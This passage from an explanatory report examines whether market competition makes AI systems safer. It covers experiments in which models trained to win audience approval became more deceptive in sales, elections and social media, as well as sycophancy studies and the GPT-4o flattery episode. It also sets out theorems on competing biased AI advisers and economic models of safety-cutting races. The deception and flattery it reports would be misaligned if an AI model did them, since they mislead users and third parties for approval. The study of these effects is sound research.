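| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation 1.7% → 4.8%; unsafe encouragement 1.6% → 1.9% |
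| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation 7.8% → 5.5%; unsafe encouragement 1.0% → 1.4% |

Nine of the ten rates of harm rose. One pitch for a watch case came to include a claim about a "soft and flexible silicone material" that was not in the product description. In a post about a bombing, "at least 78" deaths became 80. El and Zou also count populism, which they define as rhetoric that sets "us" against "them", as a harm, though many people would call some of it ordinary politics.

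Some of the paper's best-known figures combine results from different models or training methods. Its abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales figure comes from Llama after rejection fine-tuning and the deception figure from Llama after text feedback. Rejection fine-tuning raised Llama's deception by only 5.7%. The election figures pair Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation. The social media figures are the most striking, and they do come from the same model and training method. Qwen's disinformation rose by 188.6%. Under the same training, however, Llama's disinformation fell by 29% while its win rate went up.

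Qwen's deceptive sales pitches rose by 57% after rejection fine-tuning, but only from roughly 9 to 15 in 1,024. The model won almost no extra customers, so in this case more deception did not bring more success. Fine-tuning itself may have made the model less accurate. El and Zou compared the trained models with untrained ones. Training another copy on randomly chosen messages would have helped to separate the effect of fine-tuning itself from the effect of learning from buyers' choices.

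Simulated audiences are cheap and can show what a model learns when only approval counts. The experimenters also have the original product description or article, so they can tell when a message departs from it. But simulated audiences cannot show how often real people would be deceived by the result. El and Zou tested Llama's sales pitches on people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). This is close to the simulated result, which suggests that the simulated shoppers had realistic tastes. However, the people only read descriptions and never received a watch case, so they never found out what it was made of. El and Zou did not run this test for the elections or social media.

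Results also varied with the simulated people. When El and Zou replaced the biographies with basic facts such as age, education and income, the trained models still won more often. Populism rose by 19% on average and misrepresentation in sales by 18%. But election disinformation did not change on average and unsafe encouragement fell slightly, so the findings on sales and populism are more robust than the one on disinformation.

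The experiment also has no rival developers. In training, two drafts by the same model compete for approval, and a monopolist that trained its model on customers' approval could get the same result. Rivalry puts any developer that refuses to train this way at a disadvantage. A developer can still set limits. OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected El and Zou's attempt to train a model on election content, though they found no comparable restriction on sales or social media.

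### Whether people prefer flattery

Developers use customers' approval in training, which may encourage sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in 11 models from American, Chinese and European developers. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute, all from cases in which other readers had said yes. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time. According to The Decoder, one poster had hung rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins, and GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable". Across this and two other sets of questions, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

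Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute and read either a flattering or a frank reply. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a flattering or a frank chatbot. Those who talked to the flattering chatbot felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, up to 62% and 28%.

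Participants still trusted the sycophantic model more, rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again. In the study's preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that rated quality rose by 9%, or roughly half a point on a seven-point scale. Users who enjoy this kind of advice misjudge it, and some of the harm falls on other people, such as a friend or partner who never gets an apology.

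These results don't show that users would abandon a frank assistant for a flattering one. Each participant saw only one kind of reply, and people who say they would come back may not do so. The models also date from the GPT-4o generation, so the percentages don't describe the assistants on sale in late 2026 or show whether competition has since made them better or worse.

A warm, informal tone made no significant difference to how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends. The harm came from the assistant agreeing with them, so in principle a developer can make an assistant friendly without making it sycophantic.

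### The GPT-4o episodes

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that one stage of training scores a model's answers with several reward signals and makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy.

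Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. But the standard tests looked good, no pre-release test measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI released it based on the users' response, a decision it later called wrong. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see there was a problem. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

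Users' feedback was among the signals OpenAI watched over that weekend, so customers do not always accept flattery. Buyers may recognise flattery this crude as harmful but see a milder kind as good service. It is unclear whether competition contributed to the episode. OpenAI blames its own reward signals and tests and does not mention pressure from rivals. A company with no rivals could have made the same mistake with the same feedback buttons, but a company afraid of losing users may find it harder to overrule them.

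In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5. After strong protests, it brought the old model back for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). Huiqian Lai, a researcher at Syracuse University, analysed nearly 1,500 posts on X from the week of the removal. More than 33% of the posts described the chatbot as more than a tool, and 22% as a companion, The Free Press Journal reports. OpenAI (2026) said that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as "creative ideation" to another model.

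OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026. More than 20,000 people signed a petition to keep it, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) attributes the protest partly to the newer model's colder personality. This time OpenAI did not give way before the deadline. It said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That could still be half a million people if ChatGPT had 500 million users. The figure also understates the model's appeal, because only subscribers had been able to choose it. But a company can refuse a group that small without much harm to its business, and refusing would be harder if a third of its customers wanted the flattering model.

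### When reputation corrects the problem

Defenders of markets reply that a firm which misleads its customers will be found out and lose their repeat business. This can work, but it depends on how soon they find out and how much the firm then has to lose. Suppose that a firm gains g now by cheating. With probability d, its customers find out T years later, and it then loses future profits worth V. If the firm discounts future money at a rate of r a year, honesty pays when

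g < d × V ÷ (1 + r)^T.

Suppose a firm can gain $10 million by cheating, but has a 50% chance of being discovered and losing $100 million in future profits. If discovery is immediate, cheating has an expected cost of $50 million and the firm stays honest. If discovery takes 15 years, at a discount rate of 10%, the expected cost is worth only about $12 million today, which is barely enough to keep the firm honest. If competition then halves the firm's future profits, the cost falls to $6 million and the firm cheats. This is Keeley's argument about banks, with reputation in place of a charter. But competition can also restrain a firm, because customers can punish it by leaving only if they have an alternative. A reputation may therefore restrain a firm best when it has some rivals but still earns good profits.

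Credit ratings offer a test of this reasoning. Rating agencies grade how likely companies are to repay their debts. The companies pay for the grades and want high ones, while investors, who use them for free, want them to be accurate. Two agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), long dominated the business. Then a competitor, Fitch, increased its share of bond ratings in the median industry from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007.

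Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied how Moody's and S&P responded to the growth of Fitch, a smaller rival that grew faster in some industries than in others. Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings where Fitch gained share. An increase of 14 percentage points in Fitch's share was associated with a one-step upgrade for about one company in five, or one in nine when Becker and Milbourn compared each company only with itself at other times. The ratings also became worse at predicting default. By one calculation, where Fitch's share was low, companies with S&P's speculative grades were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those with its investment grades, compared with only 2.2 times where Fitch's share was high.

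Becker and Milbourn think that competition had reduced the future profits that made a good reputation worth protecting. Companies could not simply have shopped around for higher ratings, because Moody's and S&P rate nearly all American corporate bonds whether or not the issuer pays. But their finding is disputed. In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) allowed for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings. The emissions study is more convincing because it compared garages that had customers to lose with garages that had none.

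Competition can also improve advice. Becker and Milbourn note that other researchers found it had good effects among stock analysts, whose pay comes indirectly from the investors who use their recommendations. Analysts also make short-term predictions, so investors soon learn who was right, whereas a corporate bond may take ten or twenty years to mature.

But reputation helps only if buyers want what is good. New York's garages depended on repeat business, which rewarded them for leniency. A garage known for strictness would have lost customers to its neighbours. Perfect information about every garage would have made matters worse, because owners of dirty cars would have known which ones were lenient.

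On this reasoning, reputation should work well for a coding agent, because the company that pays for it can often see within hours that the code fails. It might also correct some of the deception in El and Zou's sales market, where a shopper who received a plastic watch case could return it and leave a bad review. It would work less well in politics, because a voter may never learn that a campaign statement was false. It would work even less well against flattery, since someone who loses a friend after taking sycophantic advice may blame the friend. Even a user who grew suspicious would gain little by switching if every assistant flattered in the same way. The theorem that competing biased models can serve a user well depends on their biases being different.

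## Competition among AI advisers with different biases

Competition is more likely to help users when AI assistants are biased in different directions. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove that under certain conditions a user can do almost as well with several biased AI models as with a single model that fully shares her goals. Their proof is the strongest formal argument that competition among imperfect AI systems protects users.

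### The user and the providers

A user has to choose an action, such as which drug to prescribe. The best choice depends on facts she does not fully know, such as what is wrong with the patient. Several companies, the providers, offer AI models that know something about those facts. Each provider also cares what the user does, and may want her to do something that is not best for her. Events run in this order:

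1. Each provider commits to a conversation rule, which fixes how its model replies at every point in any conversation. In practice, it trains a model and releases it with its safety filters.
2. The user learns what each rule is like, from her own experience and other people's, and decides how to question the models.
3. A case comes up. The user talks to the models, revises her beliefs and takes the action that now looks best.
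4. She and the providers each receive a payoff that depends on her action and on the facts.

The providers choose their rules at the same time, and each anticipates how the user will respond. Their choices form a Nash equilibrium if no provider could do better by changing its own rule while the others kept theirs. The theorems cover every such equilibrium, including the worst one for the user.

Economists call this kind of model Bayesian persuasion. A provider may withhold what it knows or report it vaguely, but the user understands the rule it uses to choose its messages and so knows how informative each one is.

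Write u(a, y) for the value to the user of action a when the facts are y, and Uᵢ(a, y) for its value to provider i, all on a scale from 0 to 1. The theorems require weights w₁ to wₖ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that

| w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y) | ≤ ε

for every action and every state of the facts. In words, a weighted average of the providers' goals, plus a constant, is never further than a small error ε from the user's goal. Mathematicians call the set of all such weighted averages the convex hull, so this is the convex hull condition. No single provider has to share the user's goal. Nobody has to know the weights either, because they appear only in the proof.

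### Three drug makers

Collina and colleagues illustrate the condition with medical models sponsored by drug companies. Suppose companies A, B and C each make one drug and offer a model that advises doctors. Each drug works best for a third of patients. The best drug for a patient gives a benefit of 0.60, and either of the others gives 0.45. Each company values the patient's benefit as the doctor does, but gains an extra 0.30 whenever she prescribes its drug. For a patient who needs drug A, these invented numbers give the following values.

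| Drug prescribed | Value to the doctor | Company A | Company B | Company C | Average of the companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.55 |

Company B would rather sell this patient drug B, and company C drug C. Each drug has one maker, so averaging the three companies' values adds the same 0.10 to the doctor's value for every drug. Subtracting 0.10 leaves exactly the doctor's values, so the condition holds with equal weights, c = −0.10 and ε = 0. The biases can differ in strength. If company A gained only 0.15 from its own drug, weights of ½, ¼ and ¼ on companies A, B and C would also cancel the biases.

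Because the biases cancel, at least one company always gains by telling the doctor something useful that the others have kept from her. If no model gives useful advice and the doctor prescribes drug A to everyone, patients get 0.50 on average, company A gets 0.80, and the other two companies get 0.50 each. If company B then releases a model that tells the doctor which drug each patient needs, patients get 0.60, and each company sells to a third of them and gets 0.70. Company B gains 0.20 from the release, although company A loses 0.10, so withholding useful advice was not an equilibrium.

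The three companies' gains add up to 0.30, three times the doctor's gain of 0.10. The extra 0.30 per sale only moves from one company to another, so anything that helps the doctor must raise the companies' total.

The general proof works in the same way. Any provider could switch to the conversation rule that a perfectly aligned adviser would use, and the user would then do as well as she would with that adviser. In an equilibrium no provider gains by switching, so the weighted average of their payoffs doesn't rise. That average plus the constant is within ε of the user's payoff both before and after the switch. The switch can therefore raise her payoff by at most 2ε, so she was already within 2ε of what the perfectly aligned adviser would give her.

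The guarantee weakens quickly if the biases do not cancel. If company C offered no model, the smallest possible ε would be 0.075, and the theorem would guarantee the doctor only 0.60 − 0.15 = 0.45, less than the 0.50 she can get by guessing. Competition between A and B might still help her, but the theorem would no longer prove it.

Providers must also respond to one another, even when their biases are opposite. Collina and colleagues show this with an example involving a judge, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. Two-thirds of defendants are guilty, and the lawyers' goals add up exactly to the judge's. If each lawyer behaves as if the other did not exist, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because a judge with no information convicts everyone. The defence lawyer identifies every innocent defendant, but also presents half of the guilty ones as innocent, which is as many as the judge will tolerate.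 A third of the verdicts are then wrong, the same as if the judge had convicted everyone. A prosecutor who reacted to the defence would gain by exposing those guilty defendants.

### The three theorems

The main results differ in how the user behaves and in what else has to be true.

| What the user does | Further assumption | How well she does in every equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Questions all the models and responds perfectly | An aligned adviser could lead her to the best action | Within 2ε of what an aligned adviser would give her |
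| Reports her beliefs honestly and usually, but not always, takes the action that looks best | Her information and the models' are substitutes, and conversations are long | Within 2ε of the best possible result, minus allowances for errors of estimation and choice |
| Tests every model, then uses only the best one | None beyond the convex hull condition | Within 2ε of what an aligned adviser would give her |

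The imperfect user takes each action with a probability proportional to e^(λ × its estimated value), so a larger λ makes her more consistent. With n possible actions, her inconsistency lowers her expected payoff by at most (ln n) ÷ λ, or about 0.02 for three drugs and λ = 50. "Substitutes" means roughly that her own information is less useful to her once she has the model's, as when she and the model have both seen noisy versions of the same test result.

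This version makes the user more realistic, but its guarantee applies only to extremely long conversations. Even with only three drugs and biases that cancel exactly, the formula requires more than 10²⁹ rounds to guarantee that the doctor comes within 0.1 of the best result. This is a worst-case figure, and real conversations might settle far sooner, but the formula gives no useful bound for a conversation of ordinary length.

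The most practical version is the one in which the user tests all the models and picks one. A hospital might do this before signing a contract, but it has to measure how much each model helps its doctors rather than how much the doctors like it.

### Earlier work on competing persuaders

In earlier economic research, *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) showed that competition can make persuaders reveal either more or less information. The paper compared what rivals reveal in equilibrium with what the same parties would reveal if they colluded to maximise their joint payoff. Competition is guaranteed never to leave people with strictly less information than collusion would, whatever the parties want, if and only if each party alone can supply any additional information that the whole group could supply. The result does not cover parties who choose at random between strategies.

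A drug market again shows what happens otherwise. Two companies each choose whether to reveal how well their own drug works for each consumer. Each drug works well for one consumer in five. Half of consumers always buy whichever drug looks better, and the rest buy only if a drug will probably work well for them. If both companies stay silent, each sells to 25% of consumers. If both reveal, each sells to 34%, because some cautious consumers now buy. But a company that reveals alone sells to only 20%, while its silent rival sells to 40%. Each therefore stays silent. If they merged, the combined company would reveal the information about both drugs to increase total sales, and consumers would be better informed.

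Unlike the three drug makers, these two companies cannot reveal anything about each other's products. Gentzkow and Kamenica conclude that when each company can commission trials of both drugs, a merger reduces information regardless of what consumers want. A general-purpose AI model can discuss any company's drug, which favours competition. But rivals cannot supply facts that only one company holds, such as the results of a developer's internal safety tests.

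Later papers found that competition has even stronger effects under particular conditions. Ravindran and Cui (2020), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, found that in most cases where persuaders' interests are exactly opposed, every equilibrium reveals everything. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* requires only that the providers' biases cancel out, so the providers may agree about much else, as the drug companies agree that patients should get better. In *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020), a receiver chooses only one persuader to deal with, and she gets the full benefit of the information if the persuaders are even slightly unsure what their rivals want.

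### Do real models' biases cancel?

Collina and colleagues tested whether a weighted average of models can match a person's judgments better than any single model does. For moral judgments, they used 1,000 scenarios from the ETHICS dataset. GPT-4.1-mini, told to judge with ordinary common sense, stood in for the person, and the models to be averaged were 100 versions of GPT-4.1-mini with reworded instructions. For films, they used the MovieLens database, with the average human rating as the judgment to match and 100 differently instructed models to average.

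They fitted the weights on part of the data and tested them on the rest. With all 100 models, the best weighted average had a mean squared error 52% lower than the best single model on ETHICS and 71% lower on MovieLens. The typical error (the root mean squared error) was about 31% and 46% lower. A simple average did badly, and was worse than the best single model on MovieLens. Results were similar when the models had clearly different outlooks, such as a utilitarian and a legal analyst, or an action fan and a romance fan.

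The third test used OpinionQA, a set of American opinion surveys with answers from people and from nine language models. For each of four groups of questions, Collina and colleagues sampled 50 respondents and tried to reproduce each person's answers from the models' answers. Weighted combinations of models consistently came closer than the best single model, and the error generally fell as the researchers added models.

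This supports the idea behind the condition more than the condition itself. The theorems depend on the largest error, and the average error can be small even when the error for one action in one situation is large. The ETHICS test is also easier to pass because GPT-4.1-mini plays both the "person" and the providers, so any bias built into the model cancels out. MovieLens and OpinionQA are better evidence because they use real people's views.

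The condition might also hold if developers all aimed at the user's goal and missed it in random directions, because the errors would average out over enough independent attempts. Collina and colleagues give a formula for how many are enough. With three drugs and ten possible conditions, that number is 355 providers for 95% confidence that the error is at most 0.1, and even then the user is only guaranteed a result within 0.2 of an aligned adviser's. Only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, and their errors are unlikely to be independent. Opposed commercial interests, like those of the drug makers, are more likely to produce biases that cancel out.

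A final experiment simulated the contest in which the user picks one model. It used two invented sets of payoffs and one based on film ratings, in which fans of six genres were the providers and the average viewer was the user. Each set had five or six providers, and Collina and colleagues calculated the worst equilibrium for the user with different groups of providers. She always got at least the minimum guaranteed by the theorem, and usually more. In most cases much of the benefit came from adding a second provider, which is encouraging for a market with few developers. However, a program computed the equilibria, so these results don't show that real companies would reach them.

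### Users who want different things

The original theorem covers one user, or many users with identical goals. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends it to users with different goals. The result then depends on whether providers can treat users differently, as they can with a chatbot that has a memory, or must offer everyone the same policy, as the publisher of an open-weight model does.

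If providers can personalise what each user sees, the guarantee still holds for every user under two conditions. Each provider's goal must split into separate parts, one for each user's actions, and a weighted combination of the different providers' parts for a given user must come close to her own goal. A provider can then win over a badly served user without changing what anyone else sees. The benchmark is slightly weaker than before, because it includes only information that all the relevant providers share.

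When each provider uses the same policy for every user, all users can end up uninformed. Suppose Ann and Ben must each either pick the right option out of several hundred or settle for a safe default that is worth almost nothing to them. One provider gains 0.25 if Ann picks correctly and 0.75 if Ben settles for the default. The other gains 0.25 if Ben picks correctly and 0.75 if Ann settles. If neither model gives useful information, Ann and Ben both settle and each provider gets 0.75. A provider that published the truth would inform both users and get only 0.25, so neither does. With personalisation, the first provider would inform Ann and the second would inform Ben.

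There is also an equilibrium in which both providers tell the truth, since neither can keep Ann and Ben ignorant while the other informs them. The theorem shows only that competition may not lead to this equilibrium.

The guarantee also holds for a single policy under a stricter condition, at least when models can reveal all they know. Each relevant provider's goal must itself be close to a weighted sum of users' goals, and every user's goal must have weight in at least one of those sums. Collina and colleagues found that the error on OpinionQA, with demographic groups as the users, was 30–40% larger for this condition than for the weaker one. Among political groups, the models matched very conservative respondents worst. A new user with unusual preferences can also break the guarantee for existing users under a single policy, but not under personalisation.

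This is a reason to give chatbots information about their users. But a chatbot with that information can also learn what a user likes to hear, and the theorem's guarantee holds only if the user can tell which adviser serves her best.

### Where the premises may fail

Competition cannot correct a bias that every provider shares. Suppose some patients do best with no drug, getting 0.60 without one and 0.45 with any drug. The providers no longer favour particular drugs, but a pharmacy chain pays each of them 0.20 for every prescription, for any drug. A provider gets 0.65 (0.45 plus 0.20) when such a patient takes a drug and 0.60 when the doctor learns the truth. No provider has a reason to tell her, so a hundred providers would be no better than one. Models trained on similar data may share mistakes as well as incentives.

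AI advisers probably share a bias towards flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies. On average, these models were about as sycophantic as the chatbot in their main experiment, which gave 63% more arguments for a user's initial leaning than against it. They found no sign that newer models were more sycophantic.

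The theorems also assume that users interpret biased advice correctly. In the same study, Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 participants ten decisions each, drawn from 30 tasks such as investing money and forecasting share prices. Some consulted the chatbot first and others did not. The chatbot brought the choices of people who began with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. If its flattery had misled them, their choices should have moved further apart, as 82% of 249 experts had predicted. Participants seem to have learned something from the advice and allowed for its slant.

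A more sycophantic version weakened this effect, and participants found it less useful and less enjoyable. This suggests companies have little to gain from adding more flattery but may still lose users by removing it. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave about 400 people each one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini to discuss policy or get feedback on emails. In a separate test, where a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the version instructed to put accuracy first was right 82% of the time, the ordinary version 60% and the most sycophantic version 9%. Yet participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and trusted it less than the ordinary one.

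The users did not necessarily misjudge their own interests, because the final emails were about equally good whichever version they used. But their ratings would be a poor guide to which model to trust when accuracy matters. Cheng and colleagues similarly found that people trust a flattering adviser more than a frank one. On this evidence, competition may keep flattery near its present level without eliminating it.

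When users can't see how reliable an AI model is, their checking may itself give its developer a reason to distort the answers. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a company that wants its AI to look as reliable as advertised. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, the company does best by shading some answers towards what users already believe. If they check all answers equally often, it does best by exaggerating in the other direction. No pattern of checking makes telling the truth its best policy. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* avoids this difficulty by assuming that the user already knows each model's conversation rule.

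Even if all the premises hold, the theorems show only that competition among advisers protects the user. Harm to others counts only if the user cares about it, so competition will also help a fraudster choose which pensioner to call.

An equilibrium rules out gains that one provider could make alone, but not gains that several could make by colluding. In the example with equal biases, the three drug makers' total payoff is highest when every patient gets the right drug, so even a cartel that shared its profits would want the doctor to know the truth. But if company A's extra gain per sale exceeds the others' by more than 0.45, the three companies do best by steering every patient to drug A and dividing the proceeds. Any one of them could still break this agreement by telling the truth, so the cartel would need a way to punish any company that did.

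AI models may also lack stable goals of the kind the theorems describe. Collina and colleagues mostly treat the companies as the strategic players, which is reasonable because companies choose what to release. But the proof requires each company to be able to release a perfectly aligned model. A developer whose model is biased because it wants to sell drugs can release an aligned one instead, but it can't if the bias exists because nobody knows how to train the model properly. The theorem is therefore much better suited to conflicts of interest than to the technical problem of alignment. Collina and colleagues suggest that the strategic players could also be misaligned AIs, which might be able to give honest advice when it suited them. They also acknowledge that agents that remember and adapt would not be committed to a fixed rule and would need a different theory.

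### Why competition for approval can still breed deception

El and Zou found that models trained to win over an audience usually became more deceptive. The theorem describes a different contest, so the two results need not conflict. The drug companies in the theorem want to influence what the doctor prescribes, and they benefit from a good prescription even if she consulted a rival's model. In El and Zou's experiment, training rewarded models only when the audience picked their message, regardless of what happened afterwards.

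The more important difference is that El and Zou's audience saw two messages and had no way to check them. If users could measure exactly how much each adviser helped them, a company that wanted only to be chosen would have to offer the most helpful one. But suppose an honest adviser is worth 0.60 to the doctor and appears to be worth 0.60, while a deceptive one is worth 0.50 but appears to be worth 0.70, so she picks the deceptive one. The proof then fails at the step where a provider switches to honest advice, because the doctor doesn't follow it and the provider gains nothing.

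Both results can therefore hold in the same market. A company that tests several coding agents on its own software resembles the user in the theorem, while someone who asks a chatbot whether she was right to quarrel with her sister is more like El and Zou's audience.

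## Why a race can reduce spending on safety: the economic models

Users can compare AI models only after developers release them. By then each developer has already decided how much to spend on safety and how long to test, and it made those decisions while watching its rivals. Economists have modelled this as a race. The argument that a race reduces spending on safety has three premises:

1. Speed and safety draw on the same resources. A developer has a limited number of chips, engineers and months, and what it spends on testing it can't spend on a stronger model.
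2. Arriving first pays, because the winner gains much more than those who finish later.
3. A catastrophe would hurt everyone, but each developer counts only its own share of the damage.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the term "alignment tax" for the computing power and time that safety work takes away from development. Whether arriving first pays so well is more disputed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racers may overestimate what they would gain by winning, and that by racing they make their opponents more likely to race too. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or surpasses people at a wide range of mental tasks.)

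### A small contest

To see how the premises work together, suppose N developers are competing to build a very powerful AI. Each spends a share x of its resources on speed and the rest on safety. Its chance of finishing first is its own x divided by the sum of all developers' x. If it wins, its AI causes a catastrophe with probability x, so a winner that spent 30% on speed has a 30% chance of causing one. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and nothing to the others. If there is a catastrophe, every developer loses D, whoever caused it.

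Developer i then expects

Uᵢ = [xᵢ(1 − xᵢ) − D(x₁² + … + x_N²)] ÷ (x₁ + … + x_N).

The first term in the square brackets comes from its own safe wins, and the second from catastrophes that any developer might cause. The developer raises xᵢ until a little more speed would no longer improve Uᵢ. Setting the derivative to zero gives

(1 − 2xᵢ − 2Dxᵢ)(x₁ + … + x_N) = xᵢ(1 − xᵢ) − D(x₁² + … + x_N²).

The developers are identical, so in a symmetric equilibrium they all choose the same x. Putting that into the equation and dividing by x leaves N(1 − 2x − 2Dx) = 1 − x − DNx, and therefore

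x = (N − 1) ÷ (2N − 1 + DN).

If a catastrophe costs each developer as much as a safe win is worth (D = 1), the results are as follows.

| Developers | Share spent on speed, which is also the risk of catastrophe | What each developer expects to gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 |
| 5 | 29% | −0.14 |

The risk rises with the number of developers because each becomes less likely to win. The danger of a developer's own AI matters only if that developer wins, so a lower chance of winning gives it less reason to avoid making its AI more dangerous. It also has more rivals to take the prize from.

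The developers would all prefer a slower race. If three of them cut x to 5%, each would expect to gain 0.27 instead of nothing. But any one could then raise its own x to 15% and expect 0.40, so the arrangement would not last without enforcement.

### Changing the premises

The same contest shows how much depends on each premise. Suppose that only a fraction f of the prize goes to the winner and that all the developers split the rest equally. The equilibrium becomes

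x = (N − 1)f ÷ (1 + 2(N − 1)f + DN).

With three developers and D = 1, the risk falls from 25% to 17% if f is a half, and to 8% if f is a fifth. If finishing first brings no advantage, no developer spends anything on speed.

Safety work might also help a developer win, either because customers pay for it or because the research makes models more capable. In the model with three developers, the risk falls to 17% if a dollar spent on safety advances a developer a tenth as far as a dollar spent on speed, and to zero if it advances the developer only a quarter as far. *Who's Driving?* (2025) describes another possibility, that network effects in safety investment could reverse the usual dynamics of an arms race.

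But b probably varies with the kind of harm, so developers in a race could improve the safety that buyers notice while neglecting harms to everyone else.

Making each developer bear the losses of all three (D = 3) lowers the risk only to 14%. This suggests that the prize for winning can keep a race dangerous even when developers take full account of the harm.

### What developers know about their rivals

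Much of the later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). Each of n teams has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, which is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

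When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the solution is short. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth se. But it also makes its AI more dangerous by ε in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, so

s = μ ÷ (en),

up to a maximum of 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − s. It rises with the number of teams and with enmity, and it falls as capability comes to matter more than cutting corners.

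Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. For μ = 2 and e = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster.

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about anyone's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In the model, disaster is least likely when teams know neither their own capability nor anyone else's. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, since it will probably lose otherwise. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader takes risks if the second team is close behind. A leader ahead by Δ chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, where e is the enmity between teams, or full safety if its lead is larger than e. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.1, its AI has a 90% chance of causing a disaster.

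The frontier in late 2026 looks like this last case, since public rankings put the best models a few points apart. But developers know less about one another's unreleased models, which may matter more in a race.

Adding teams can reduce the danger. When each team knows only its own capability, a disaster is likely only if even the most capable team is weak, and that becomes less likely as more teams take part. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five.

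The risk depends heavily on the size of the first-mover advantage, which enters through e. For two teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, with μ = 1, halving e from 1 to 0.5 lowers the chance of disaster from 50% to zero. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which extends the model, suggests that a firm might prefer a rival's success to a disaster because the first-mover advantage may be weak or because a disaster could threaten the wider economy. The risk also depends on cutting corners being an effective way to get ahead. If capability almost entirely decides who wins, the risk is low even among enemies.

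Armstrong and colleagues chose these assumptions for simplicity and did not estimate e or μ from data. Each team in their model also sets its safety level only once. A real developer might become much more careful if it saw alarming behaviour near the finish, and in that case learning more about its own progress could make the race safer.

### How many developers make a race worse

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models competing firms that share a fixed pool of resources, each of which can spend its share on speed or on safety. In the model, when more firms share the pool, more of it goes to speed and less to safety, so AGI arrives sooner and a catastrophe is more likely when it arrives.

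They also find a critical number of firms, below which firms expect to gain from AGI and above which they race even though they expect to lose. For example, in the small contest with five developers, each expects −0.14. Each still races, because a developer that dropped out while the others kept going would expect −0.29. It would still suffer any catastrophe but would have no chance of winning the prize.

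This may explain why the heads of some AI companies warn that AI could be catastrophic while spending billions to build it. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, quotes Bueno de Mesquita as suggesting that firms may support industry-wide rules because these reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. A company that asks for regulation could therefore be both sincere and acting in its own interest.

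Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on the number of firms. Below the critical number, extra resources may make AGI safer because firms can do more safety work while also developing faster. Above it, extra resources make AGI more dangerous. This complicates proposals to restrict access to computing power. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, Dziuda favours limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. The economists also see merit in a cautious government project, partly because it might lead private firms to slow down.

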